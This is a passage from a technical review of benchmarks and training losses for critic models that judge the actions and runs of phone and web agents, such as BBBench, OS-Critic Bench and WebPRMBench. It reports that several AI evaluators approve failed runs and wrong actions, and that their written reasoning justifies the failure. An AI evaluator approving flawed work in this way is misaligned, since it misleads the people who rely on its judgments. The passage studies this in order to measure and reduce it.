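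On a page with more actions, ranking distractors above suboptimal actions barely lowers NDCG. An average BBBench page has roughly three optimal actions, one suboptimal action, five distractors and 22 unrelated errors. If a critic ranks such a page perfectly except that it puts all five distractors above the suboptimal action, its PPA for that boundary is 0%, but its NDCG is still 0.986. NDCG is also well above zero for a random ranking of the same page, averaging about 0.49 over the full list and about 0.21 over the first eight ranks.

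The last measure is the score margin, which Sun and colleagues define as the average score of correct actions minus the average score of incorrect ones, over the whole test. A negative margin is a bad sign, but a critic with a positive margin can still score the wrong action higher at most steps. For example, if the right action scores 9 and the wrong one 1 at one step, and the right action scores 4 and the wrong one 5 at each of two other steps, the margin is +2.

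The size of a margin also depends on how the score is scaled. BBCritic's score is a cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors align, divided by 0.02. Its scores of 8.56 for the Subscribe button and 7.38 for the × that clears the search bar correspond to similarities of 0.171 and 0.148. Dividing by 0.01 instead would double every margin without changing any ranking.

### Three critics on one page

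Sun and colleagues list scores for 11 of the 36 candidates on the YouTube page, where the agent has to subscribe to OpenAI's channel. These scores are enough to calculate most of the measures by hand.

| Candidate | Level | BBCritic | GPT-5 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe button | optimal | 8.56 | 2.90 | −4.66 |
| Subscribe button, at the edge | optimal | 8.50 | 2.90 | −4.62 |
| Channel menu | suboptimal | 7.66 | 0.80 | −5.09 |
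| OpenAI avatar | suboptimal | 7.47 | 0.30 | −5.09 |
| × that clears the search | distractor | 7.38 | 0.35 | −3.98 |
| Search bar, right | distractor | 7.12 | 0.20 | −3.92 |
| Search bar, left | distractor | 6.81 | 0.40 | −4.16 |
| Home | unrelated | 6.78 | −0.90 | −4.56 |
| Back | unrelated | 5.91 | 0.20 | −4.56 |
| Open an app, without a name | unrelated | 5.31 | −0.80 | −3.81 |
| Type an empty string | unrelated | 5.28 | 0.30 | −4.84 |

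Two suboptimal actions and three distractors make six pairs. BBCritic orders all six correctly. GPT-5 orders four correctly, because it scores the channel menu above all three distractors but the avatar above only the right side of the search bar. GAIA orders none correctly, because its two lowest scores are for the suboptimal actions.

| Measure on these 11 candidates | BBCritic | GPT-5 | GAIA |
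|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal above suboptimal (4 pairs) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Suboptimal above distractor (6 pairs) | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Distractor above unrelated (12 pairs) | 100% | 88% | 75% |
| Optimal above distractor (6 pairs) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reciprocal rank of the first Subscribe tap | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| NDCG | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

GPT-5 has an almost perfect NDCG despite getting a third of the pairs at the hardest boundary wrong. GAIA's worst problem doesn't show up in the three adjacent comparisons. It scores every listed distractor above both Subscribe taps and gives its highest score to opening an app without naming one, so an agent that followed this ranking would try to open an unnamed app instead of tapping Subscribe.

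GAIA, by contrast, accepts both Subscribe taps and rejects the other nine actions, so its false acceptance rate on the same candidates is zero. If slow routes count as right, its only errors are rejecting the two suboptimal actions. Sun and colleagues say GAIA also misclassifies the seven distractors and unrelated errors, but it is right to reject all seven.

### What a single logit means

The contradiction comes from how BBBench turns GAIA's output into a score. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a number called a logit for every word it could write. It then converts these logits into probabilities by comparing them with one another:

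P(word) = exp(*z*_word) / Σ exp(*z*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 10 to every logit changes none of the probabilities, so a logit on its own has no fixed meaning. To find out how strongly a critic favours "Correct" over "Wrong", one has to take the difference between the two logits:

P(Correct, out of the two) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*_Correct − *z*_Wrong))).

BBBench applies this formula to the "Correct" logit alone, which is the same as assuming that the "Wrong" logit is zero for every action. The Subscribe button then scores 0.9% and the × scores 1.8%, although GAIA accepted the Subscribe button and rejected the ×.

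If GAIA's verdict is whichever word has the higher logit, the missing "Wrong" logit must have been below −4.66 for the Subscribe button and above −3.98 for the ×. If the score were the difference between the two logits, both Subscribe taps would get more than 50% and the other nine candidates less than 50%. GAIA's accuracy at ranking optimal actions above distractors would then be 100% on this page instead of 0%. Its ranking of suboptimal actions against distractors might or might not improve, because it rejected all of them and we can't tell from the verdicts by how much.

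Researchers in document search had found this problem by 2020. In *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020) trained a language model to answer "true" or "false" to whether a document is relevant to a query. Ranking documents by the logit for "true" alone gave results close to zero on the usual measures. Comparing the two logits gave an MRR of 0.383 within the top ten results, against 0.184 for the keyword search whose results the model was reordering.

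GAIA's raw logit has some use, since it ranks optimal actions above suboptimal ones in about 77% of pairs across BBBench. But in GAIA's own system, the critic selects only from the actions it accepts, so on the YouTube page it would select Subscribe.

Sun and colleagues treat GAIA's scores on this page as evidence that training on correct/incorrect labels erases the differences between levels. GAIA rejects both slow routes and distractors, which gives their argument some support. The low rank of the Subscribe button is probably an artefact of the scoring, so it doesn't support the argument. It is unknown how much of GAIA's low overall score on BBBench has the same cause. Finding out would only require rerunning the test and saving the second logit, which GAIA already computes for every candidate.

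### Scores that models write out

General models such as GPT-5 do not have a "Correct" logit to read, so Sun and colleagues ask them for a score from 0 to 10. But GPT-5's scores on the YouTube page range from −0.90 to 2.90, so they must have come from another procedure, which the paper does not describe.

Written scores produce many ties. A model that uses whole numbers from 0 to 10 has only 11 possible scores for about 31 candidates. PPA handles ties sensibly by giving half credit. NDCG needs a definite order, and Sun and colleagues do not explain how they break ties. The candidates on the YouTube page seem to be numbered from best level to worst, so if the program kept tied candidates in that order, a model that gave every action a 5 would get a perfect NDCG.

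Ties may also explain some below-chance results on WebRewardBench. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate actions from 1 to 5 and averaged five ratings for each. On the WebArena part, it ranked the right action first at 5.8% of steps, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o-mini may have rated wrong actions higher that often, but it would also score far below chance if it often gave several actions the same rating and the scoring counted a tie for first place as a failure.

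A finer scale can improve the measured result without any change to the model. For critics that work through a checklist of subgoals, Kim and colleagues compute the score from the probabilities of the answers instead of the answers themselves:

score = average over subgoals of P(Yes) + ½ P(In Progress).

Allowing "In Progress" as an answer raised GPT-4o-mini's top-1 accuracy from 33.5% to 40.7%. *ProRank* (2025) describes the same problem in document search, where a model that outputs only 1 or 0 cannot order the documents that receive the same digit. It solves this by comparing the logits of the two digits. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) found that comparing "Yes" and "No" logits ranked books better than asking for a score from 0 to 10. The change to logits also came with a change to models built for ranking, so the scoring method may not account for all of the improvement.

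A benchmark that takes scores from one model's logits, another's similarities and a third's written answers therefore partly compares methods of extracting scores. Comparing the models' verdicts or top choices would be fairer, as long as each model produces them the way its developers intended.

### Results that BBBench leaves out

BBBench gives PPA only for neighbouring levels. It leaves out the comparison between optimal actions and semantic distractors, which most directly tests whether a tempting wrong action can beat the best right one. This result cannot be inferred from the published numbers, because a model that has trouble ranking suboptimal actions above distractors may still rank optimal actions above them. On the YouTube page, GPT-5 gets only 67% on the first comparison but 100% on the second.

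Two of the three published comparisons also depend on the suboptimal actions. There are only 652 of these, and six come from the YouTube page alone. Sun and colleagues do not report how many pages or pairs each comparison uses, or how uncertain the results are, so a difference of two or three points between models could easily be noise.

Sun and colleagues also don't report top-1 accuracy on BBBench, although they designed BBCritic for best-of-*N* selection. The shortest list they score there is the top eight, and a critic can do fairly well on it even if it ranks a distractor first. They report top-1 results for AndroidControl, but they count an action as right only if it matches the recording.

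BBBench has no separate score for the candidates that came from rollouts. Anyone with the critics' scores and the source of each candidate could calculate this score and the optimal-versus-distractor comparison without new labels.

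## What the tests have found

On BBBench, most models can tell the best action from a slower one that also works, but few can tell an action that works from one that merely looks relevant. The table gives pairwise preference accuracy at each boundary, where guessing gives 50%, and NDCG over the full list of candidates. Sun and colleagues or other researchers tuned GAIA, BBCritic and GUI-Critic-R1 (the critic from Wanyan and colleagues). The other models are general-purpose, except MAI-UI, which its developers built to operate screens.

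| Model | Optimal above suboptimal | Suboptimal above distractor | Distractor above unrelated | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.7% | 62.5% | 71.4% | 0.726 |
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 59.8% | 75.0% | 0.845 |
| BBCritic-7B | 78.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% | 0.832 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.2% | 52.3% | 74.4% | 0.752 |
| BBCritic-3B | 81.0% | 51.2% | 66.1% | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.6% | 50.7% | 66.3% | 0.555 |
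| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 48.0% | 69.6% | 0.807 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 26.5% | 47.6% | 37.0% | 0.385 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 86.9% | 47.2% | 66.1% | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.3% | 46.9% | 57.6% | 0.778 |
| GAIA | 77.2% | 45.7% | 55.3% | 0.635 |
| MAI-UI | 66.6% | 40.2% | 61.4% | 0.618 |

Claude Sonnet 4.0 has the best score at the first boundary but is slightly below chance at the second. On the sweater page, a critic with these scores would usually rank Buy Now above Add to Cart, but would rank the cart icon above Add to Cart about half the time. One possible reason is that the optimal action often repeats the wording of the instruction, as the Subscribe button does when the task is to subscribe. A suboptimal action may match the wording no better than a distractor does, so the critic has to predict what each tap would do.

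Mistakes between distractors and unrelated errors matter less, because neither kind of action advances the task.

BBCritic-7B wrongly orders 47% of the pairs that match a suboptimal action with a distractor, which doesn't support Sun and colleagues' claim that their method keeps the two apart, "resolving the confusion seen in baselines". It does better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on, by 5.8 points, but no better than Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no critic training, and worse than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. More data of the same kind helps slowly. When Sun and colleagues trained the smaller BBCritic on AndroidControl alone, using all of the data instead of a quarter raised accuracy on these pairs from 48.2% to 51.2%. BBCritic's stronger result is on the ranking as a whole, where it comes close to GPT-5 despite being a small model.

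The labels may also make this boundary look harder than it should. The annotators could replay a disputed action and see the result, while the critic has only a still screenshot. Sun and colleagues do not report how well people do with the screenshot alone. If people agreed with the labels on only 75% of pairs, GPT-5's 60% would be much weaker evidence of a flaw in the model.

### How precise the BBBench scores are

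The comparison with distractors depends on 652 suboptimal actions. If each of them were an independent observation, the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% would be roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 652) = 3.8 percentage points.

But some pages contain several suboptimal actions. The YouTube page has six, and a critic that misunderstands a page is likely to misjudge several of them together. If suboptimal actions came three to a page and a critic got each page either entirely right or entirely wrong, there would be only about 217 independent observations, and the margin of error would grow to 6.7 points. The 591 pages also come from just 102 tasks, which could widen the margin further.

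Given a margin of error of four to seven points, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score above chance and MAI-UI scores below it. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and both versions of BBCritic are indistinguishable from guessing, and GAIA is a borderline case. The margin of error for the difference between two models is somewhat smaller, since both were tested on the same pages, but calculating it would require page-by-page results.

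Frequent ties in the scores that general models write could also pull their accuracy towards 50%. If Gemini 3 Pro gave both items the same score in 40% of the pairs at the difficult boundary, it must have ordered about 71% of the other pairs correctly.

Gemini 3 Flash may have ranked poorly because many candidates never received a usable score. Its NDCG is 0.551 for the first eight ranks and 0.555 for the full list. With the full list, GPT-4o rises from 0.749 to 0.807 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.670 to 0.778, because right actions ranked ninth or lower start to count. A model that really ranked actions as badly as Gemini 3 Flash appears to should also gain a lot. Gemini 3 Pro gains unusually little too, so its results may have the same problem.

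Sun and colleagues accessed the commercial models in January 2026. The models' developers have since released newer ones, so the table describes evaluators from early 2026.

### Critics that score below their base model

GAIA and GUI-Critic-R1 were both trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and both have a lower NDCG than that base model. Sun and colleagues conclude that training on correct/incorrect labels destroyed some of the base model's ability to grade actions. The scoring method could explain much of this result, because BBBench uses the raw "Correct" logit as the score from each of these two critics, but uses a number the base model writes out as its score.

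GUI-Critic-R1's results are hard to explain unless its logit carries information about the actions but with the wrong sign. It scores suboptimal actions above optimal ones in 73.5% of pairs, and its NDCG for the first eight ranks is 0.064, compared with about 0.21 for a random order of an average page. Both results are far below chance, whereas a critic that had only lost its ability to grade would be near chance. Reversing all of its scores would rank 73.5% of pairs correctly at the first boundary, about the same as its base model, and 63.0% at the last one, better than its base model.

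GAIA is within three points of its base model at all three published boundaries, and ahead at the first, but its NDCG is 14 points lower. Most of that shortfall must come from something the three comparisons don't measure, such as the order of optimal actions and distractors. The missing "Wrong" logit scrambled that order on the YouTube page. The treatment of ties in the base model's written scores could also have contributed.

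OS-Critic Bench avoids the problem by having models give a verdict. Wu and colleagues found GUI-Critic-R1 slightly more accurate on it than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 59.5% to 58.3%. The difference is only nine of 738 actions, which is too small to show that the training helped, but the result does not suggest a collapse either.

In *Bel*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three policies propose their most likely action and eight samples at each recorded step, and let various judges choose among them. A judge could replace the most likely action only if that action scored below a threshold and another candidate outscored it by a margin. GUI-Critic-R1's score for each action was the probability it gave to "Correct", which takes the competing words into account. With this critic choosing, the share of right steps, averaged over six test sets, rose from 60.7% to 61.9% for one policy, from 65.4% to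 66.0% for another and from 46.7% to 53.0% for the third. A critic that consistently ranked actions backwards could not have produced these gains.

GAIA's critic did even better on recorded website tasks, although it was trained on phone tasks. It raised the three policies' scores from 38.0% to 45.3%, from 47.8% to 50.3% and from 19.3% to 30.8%. These results are slightly inflated because Fan and colleagues gave the critic the better of two selection rules.

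These results show that both critics give useful judgments, but not that they judge better than their base model, which the comparison did not include. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer general model that simply answers whether the action is the right next step, beat GUI-Critic-R1 for all three policies on the six test sets. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B did no better than Qwen3-VL-8B.

Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence against correct/incorrect training with an experiment that varies only the training objective and the number of negatives. With 16 negatives per step, a critic trained on correct/incorrect labels picked the reference action at 50.8% of AndroidControl steps, while one trained to rank the reference action above the rest picked it at 66.4%. This experiment does not rely on reading one logit out of two. But it measures agreement with recorded actions, so it does not show that correct/incorrect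 training makes a critic worse at distinguishing the four levels.

### How many wrong actions get through

OS-Critic Bench is the purest test of harvested mistakes, because every action in it is a real proposal from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and human experts decided which were wrong. Wu and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The two together reveal how often each model approves a wrong action. If *A* is the number of right actions a model accepts and *E* its total number of errors, then

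F1 = 2*A* / (2*A* + *E*).

GPT-5 is 68.16% accurate, so it made 503 correct judgements and 235 errors. Its F1 of 67.94% then implies that it accepted 249 right actions, and the other 254 correct judgements must be rejections of wrong ones. The same calculation for every model, platform by platform, limits how many wrong actions the test can contain, since no model can correctly reject more of them than there are. The total must lie between 323 and 389, which gives these ranges:

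| Model | Accuracy | Wrong actions accepted | Right actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 21–35% | 60–71% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | 42–52% | 76–91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 33–44% | 68–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 24–37% | 60–71% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 47–56% | 69–83% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 66–72% | 79–94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% | 60–67% | 73–87% |

The numbers of correct judgements made by GPT-5 and OS-Oracle-7B differ by only one. But if each model could veto actions, OS-Oracle-7B would let through about half of the wrong ones, while GPT-5 would stop most of the wrong ones and also block around a third of the right ones. GUI-Critic-R1 does slightly better than its base model because it is more lenient, accepting 27 more right actions and 18 more wrong ones.

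Qwen2.5-VL-7B judges its own proposals here and approves between 67% and 76% of them, although only about half are correct. GPT-4o also approves too many actions, even though it did not produce any of them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show no clear bias toward approving or rejecting. Not all trained evaluators are lenient. SE-WSM-7B accepts only 38 of at least 349 correct actions, and its accuracy is 48.9%.

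These rates apply to the mistakes of one small, dated model. A critic's false acceptance rate could be higher or lower on a current agent's mistakes.

The way an action is presented to a critic also affects which errors the critic accepts. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, argue that critics tend to trust the agent's description of its next action. If an agent announces a double-click on the right folder but gives coordinates that miss it, a critic that mainly reads the description will approve. Fan and colleagues found a related effect when the judge was given no description. It chose better actions when they drew each tap on the screenshot than when they gave it the same screenshot with the coordinates as text. Critics therefore accept some errors because they fail to see where the tap lands, even though they understand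 the task.

### Choosing one action out of five

For browser agents, WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench both ask an evaluator to find the one right action among five, with wrong actions that come from language models, but their scores are not interchangeable. The larger critic in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, the work that introduced WebRewardBench, ranked the right action first at 95.7% of steps on the WebArena part of WebRewardBench. According to results collected in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, the same critic scored 43.9% on the WebArena part of WebPRMBench and 25.5% on the part drawn from WorkArena, a set of office tasks. Guessing would score 20%. The two tests use different steps and different wrong actions. The critic also works from a checklist of subgoals, so poor checklists may account for some of the drop.

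In 2026, Peng and colleagues tested newer models on WebPRMBench but left out the part built from Mind2Web, which overlaps with several critics' training data. Leaving it out makes a large difference, since Zhang and colleagues' WebArbiter-7B ranks the right action first at 89.5% of Mind2Web steps and at about 70% of steps elsewhere. The table gives averages over the three remaining parts.

| Evaluator | Pairs judged correctly | Right action ranked first |
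|---|---|---|
| WEB-SHEPHERD's 8B critic | 59.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 66.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.9% | 68.7% |
| SurfPRM (Qwen3.5-9B) | 86.3% | 68.3% |
| WebArbiter-7B | 86.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B critic with predicted outcomes | 86.9% | 67.1% |

The differences among the top scores mean little. AssistantBench's 30 steps make up a third of the average, so one step there changes it by 1.1 points. If every step counts equally, the order nearly reverses, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranking the right action first at 68.2% of steps, GPT-5 at 67.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash at 66.8% and SurfPRM at 66.1%.

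SurfPRM's two scores show that its errors cluster. If its four comparisons at a step were independent, each with an 86.3% chance of being right, it would win all four at

0.863⁴ = 55% of steps.

It prefers the right action to all four supposedly wrong ones at 68.3% of steps. At the steps it gets wrong, it loses about 1.7 of the four comparisons on average. If the comparisons were independent, the average would be 1.2. When Gemini 3.7 Flash gets a step wrong, it loses about 2.3 comparisons on average, so it typically prefers two or more of the supposedly wrong actions to the right one.

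Those steps may be hard, or the reference action may be a poor choice or one of several good ones, in which case a capable judge would prefer some of the alternatives. General models' results have stayed flat over time, which fits the second explanation. GPT-4o, from 2024, judges more pairs correctly than any of the newer general models, though it gets all four comparisons at a step right less often. If the labels were sound, stronger models should improve on both measures. But different teams ran these models, perhaps with different prompts, and Zhang and colleagues filtered the test for invalid negatives. Having people reread the steps that several strong judges miss would be an inexpensive way to find out.

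*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* offers some evidence about why evaluators choose wrongly. In one experiment, the evaluator was given a separate model's predictions of what each action would change on the page. Over all four parts of WebPRMBench, this raised the rate at which an untrained Qwen2.5-7B ranked the right action first from 42.8% to 54.7%, and the rate for the 3B version from 26.8% to 43.0%. Neither evaluator had learned anything new about judging, so their earlier errors evidently came partly from failing to foresee what the actions would do. On BBBench, a suboptimal action also differs from a distractor in what it would do.

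### The lean towards approval

Evaluators of finished runs also approve too much, even though they can see the results of every action. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They gave multimodal models about 1,300 runs as sequences of screenshots and actions, and asked them to judge each one a success, partial success or failure. The runs came from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks where the agent succeeded 47% of the time, and from OSWorld, where a different agent succeeded 22% of the time. Scripts that inspect the final state supplied the correct answers, after the researchers repaired faulty scripts for VisualWebArena.

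| Evaluator | Failed runs approved | Successful runs approved | Excess approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 96% | +41 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 96% | +37 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 94% | +27 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 90% | +19 points |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 86% | +8 points |

The last column is the share of runs that the evaluator approved minus the share that succeeded. It somewhat overstates the bias toward approval, because more runs failed than succeeded, which leaves more chances for false approvals than for false rejections. An unbiased evaluator as accurate overall as GPT-5, misjudging 19% of successes and 19% of failures, would still show a difference of about six points. GPT-5's eight points are therefore weak evidence of bias. The same calculation accounts for about 10 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 27 points, which still leaves a substantial bias.

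A preference for a model's own work does not fully explain the bias, because GPT-4.1 belongs to a different family from the agents it judged, and the evaluators did not see any text that the agents had written. The usual remedies did not help much. On VisualWebArena, an evaluator that reasoned step by step detected 47% of failed runs. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts raised this to 48%, and a longer thinking phase raised it to 55%. Asking only for success or failure, without the middle option, lowered it to 36%.

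Voting fails because the errors are not random. When Andrade and colleagues sampled many verdicts on failed VisualWebArena runs, 48% of the samples were right. If an evaluator is wrong about a run more often than it is right, the majority verdict will usually be wrong too, however many verdicts are sampled. They also found that the evaluator's written reasoning tends to justify the run. In one example, the task is to buy the cheapest product of a given type, and the agent searches, opens the first result and adds it to the cart. The evaluator approves, although the agent never sorted by price or checked out.

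Having the evaluator describe a good run before seeing the actual one did help. In Andrade and colleagues' method, the model bases this description on only the task and the opening screenshot. The method raised detection of failures from 55% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 78% to 87% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash also approved fewer successful runs, 88% instead of 94%. Some of those extra rejections are debatable, since the scripts accept a run in which the agent bought the first result without comparing prices, if that result happened to be the cheapest.

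An evaluator can score well on another benchmark and still have the bias. Andrade and colleagues' ordinary evaluator, without the extra step, had the best results at the time on AgentRewardBench, a test of how well models judge web agents' runs, but it missed about half of the failures on VisualWebArena. Weak agents and broken websites can produce obvious failures, such as long loops or "page not found" errors, and a test full of them makes an evaluator seem good at catching failures. Wu and colleagues also describe a strong acceptance bias in general models that judge computer-use agents, citing CUARewardBench, which covers desktop runs, as part of the evidence.

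Like harvested actions, the failed runs in Andrade and colleagues' study are real agent mistakes. But a failed run may contain many sensible actions, and the judge can see how the run ended. The false acceptance rates from OS-Critic Bench come from a task closer to that of a critic with a veto. On that benchmark too, the smaller and older general models approve too much, and GPT-5 shows no clear lean toward approving or rejecting, although the two tests use different tasks and labels.

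## What happens when critics are trained on harvested errors

Researchers can use harvested errors to train a critic as well as to test one. GAIA learns from one action at a time and classifies it as "correct" or "wrong". BBCritic learns from all the candidate actions for a step together, and training raises the reference action's score relative to the others. Sun and colleagues argue that this comparison preserves the differences between wrong actions and makes the critic robust to bad labels.

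### How BBCritic computes a score

BBCritic is a version of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, that outputs vectors instead of text. The network first processes the instruction with the screenshot. It then processes each candidate action with the same screenshot, marked where a click would land. Its internal state at the end of each input serves as the vector, and the score is

*s* = cos(*v*_instruction, *v*_action) / τ,

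where the temperature τ is 0.02. (This is a different temperature from the one used in sampling actions.) The reasoning behind the design is that an instruction and the best action for it express the same intention, so their vectors should point in the same direction.

The 3B version takes 1.56 seconds per step, while a Qwen2.5-VL-7B that writes out its reasoning takes 5.89. But the network encodes each action without the instruction, so the vector has to capture whatever might matter for any task. Sun and colleagues list the history among the critic's inputs but don't mention it when they describe the two encodings. A critic without the history could tell whether the sweater was already in the cart only if the current page showed it.

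### Two training objectives

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to an action's score gives the strength of the push on that score. Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes/no questions, handles each action separately. For a negative with score *s*,

loss = −log(1 − σ(*s*)), gradient = σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)).

The push depends only on the action's own score. InfoNCE, the loss that BBCritic uses, handles the candidates for a step together:

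loss = −log *P*₊, where *P*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σ exp(*s*).

The sum runs over the reference action and all the negatives, and *P*₊ is the reference action's share. The gradient for negative *k* is *P*ₖ, so each negative gets a push in proportion to its share of the total. (Sun and colleagues divide by τ again in their version of this formula, although the scores already include it. This is probably a slip in the notation.)

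Suppose a critic in training gives a score of 2 to Buy Now, the reference action on the sweater page, 1 to the cart icon, and −2 to Back.

| Action | Score | Push from binary cross-entropy | Push from InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy Now | 2 | up 0.12 | up 0.28 |
| Cart icon | 1 | down 0.73 | down 0.27 |
| Back | −2 | down 0.12 | down 0.01 |

Both losses push the cart icon down harder than Back, by a factor of 6 for binary cross-entropy and 20 for InfoNCE. Sun and colleagues write that binary cross-entropy "suppresses all negatives equally", but under their own gradient it does not. The losses differ in degree, and the difference grows with the number of easy negatives. If the page had 57 actions like Back, for a total of 58 negatives (the parser's average per step), the cart icon would get 10% of the total downward push from binary cross-entropy and 26% from InfoNCE.

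Unlike binary cross-entropy, InfoNCE nearly stops lowering a wrong action's score once the reference action is far ahead. If the score of Buy Now, the reference action, rises to 6, InfoNCE's gradient on the cart icon's score falls from 0.27 to 0.007. Binary cross-entropy's gradient on the icon's score stays at 0.73 because it doesn't depend on Buy Now's score.

When Sun and colleagues increased the number of negatives in their comparison of the two losses, the critic trained with binary cross-entropy ended up with a negative score margin, while the one trained with InfoNCE kept improving. This is good evidence for InfoNCE when each reference action comes with dozens of negatives, but weaker evidence against critics like GAIA, whose training data are half positive and half negative. Binary losses can also produce good vectors. Sun and colleagues mention SigLIP, which learned to match images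 with captions from a separate yes/no loss for each pair.

*VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) trains a critic to compare the screenshots before and after an action. The critic first learns to match the visible change with the action that caused it, using InfoNCE, and then learns to judge whether the action succeeded, using binary cross-entropy.

### When the negative is a valid action

InfoNCE pushes hardest on the negatives that most resemble the right action, and these are often valid. Suppose the right action is Buy Now, and the policy sampled Add to Cart, a valid action that the harvest labels as a negative. A critic with good judgement might score Buy Now 2, Add to Cart 1.5 and the cart icon 1. InfoNCE then pushes Add to Cart down with a force of 0.31 and the cart icon with a force of 0.19. It pushes harder on Add to Cart because the critic correctly scored it higher, and this narrows the gap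 between Add to Cart and the cart icon until they score the same.

Binary cross-entropy does this too, with forces of 0.82 and 0.73. The advantage of InfoNCE is that its forces shrink as Buy Now's score rises. Once Buy Now scores 6, the forces on Add to Cart and the cart icon are both about 0.01. Sun and colleagues are therefore right that InfoNCE does not force a suboptimal action's score all the way down. But neither loss trains the critic to keep Add to Cart above the cart icon, because the harvest gives both the same label. That order can come only from the base model or from other recordings in which someone tapped Add to Cart.

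A lower temperature concentrates the loss more on the nearest negatives. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, show that only the nearest negative matters as τ approaches zero, and that all negatives count equally as τ grows. On the YouTube page, BBCritic scores the × that clears the search bar at 7.38 and typing an empty string at 5.28. If both were used as negatives, the × would be pushed away about eight times as strongly as typing the empty string. With the same vectors and a τ of 0.3, it would be pushed away only 1.15 times as strongly.

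Wang and Liu trained image models without labels, treating every other image as a negative even if it showed the same kind of object. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 79.8% at a temperature (τ) of 0.07 and 83.3% at 0.3. They blame the lower score on the model pushing apart images that belong together. BBCritic's τ is much lower, at 0.02, but its similarities are also tightly bunched, and a temperature is only low relative to how widely the similarities are spread. Wang and Liu's result is therefore evidence of a possible cause of the damage, but doesn't establish that it happened in BBCritic.

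Research on search engines measures the effect more directly. According to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), training on relevant passages as negatives penalizes a model for correct predictions and can severely degrade it. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini and then GPT-4o to find such passages in seven training sets. In MS MARCO, between 56% and 67% of the training questions had at least one (the paper's text and counts differ). Relabelling these passages as relevant raised the average NDCG of one retriever from 0.508 to 0.515 and that of another from 0.504 to 0.518.

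Deleting the mislabelled passages had hardly any effect, giving 0.511 and 0.502. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra positives, and the mislabelled negatives had done little harm. This is only partly reassuring for BBCritic, because most affected questions had just one or two mislabelled passages among about 25 negatives. The share of mislabelled negatives among harvested agent actions may be several times higher.

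Some search developers automatically remove suspicious negatives. For *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a retriever for page images, they used a separate model to drop any negative whose similarity to the query was at least 95% of the positive's. Sun and colleagues trained BBCritic without extra filtering. On the YouTube page, such a filter using BBCritic's own scores would have dropped the tap at the edge of the Subscribe button (99% of the best score) but kept the channel menu (89%), even though both are valid.

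### Random noise and systematic errors

To support their claim of robustness, Sun and colleagues flipped training labels at random and retrained the critics. The binary critics' margins and success rates collapsed, while BBCritic's stayed fairly stable. But mislabelled actions in a harvest occur wherever agents and demonstrators reach the same goal in different ways, not at random.

Wang and colleagues give an example from GAIA. Some screens let an agent go back either by tapping an icon or by using the phone's own Back command. Both actions do the same thing, but only one is in the recording, so the other counts as wrong. The first version of their critic chose the unrecorded action. The second version, trained on more harvested data, chose the recorded one. Wang and colleagues present this as a correction, though they acknowledge that both actions were valid. The second version may just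 have learned the data set's convention.

Research on label noise suggests that the pattern of errors matters. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) report that with *c* classes and errors spread evenly, the best possible classifier keeps working until the share of wrong labels exceeds (*c* − 1)/*c*, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. But when they concentrated the errors in the most damaging places, a small neural network's accuracy fell significantly with 10% or 20% of the labels wrong.

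Other experiments found structured errors less harmful. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) biased the wrong labels of handwritten digits towards easily confused classes, and networks still learned well as long as the correct label remained the most common one. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) found that realistic errors usually did less harm than random ones on a set of photographs with 100 classes, because the realistic errors mostly confused similar classes.

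These results are compatible if training depends on the right label being the most common one for each kind of example. Random flips keep it the most common for every kind as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels, but harvesting can make the wrong label more common for some kinds. If demonstrators always use the Back command and agents often tap the icon, nearly every harvested tap on the icon has the wrong label, even if such taps make up only 1% of the data.

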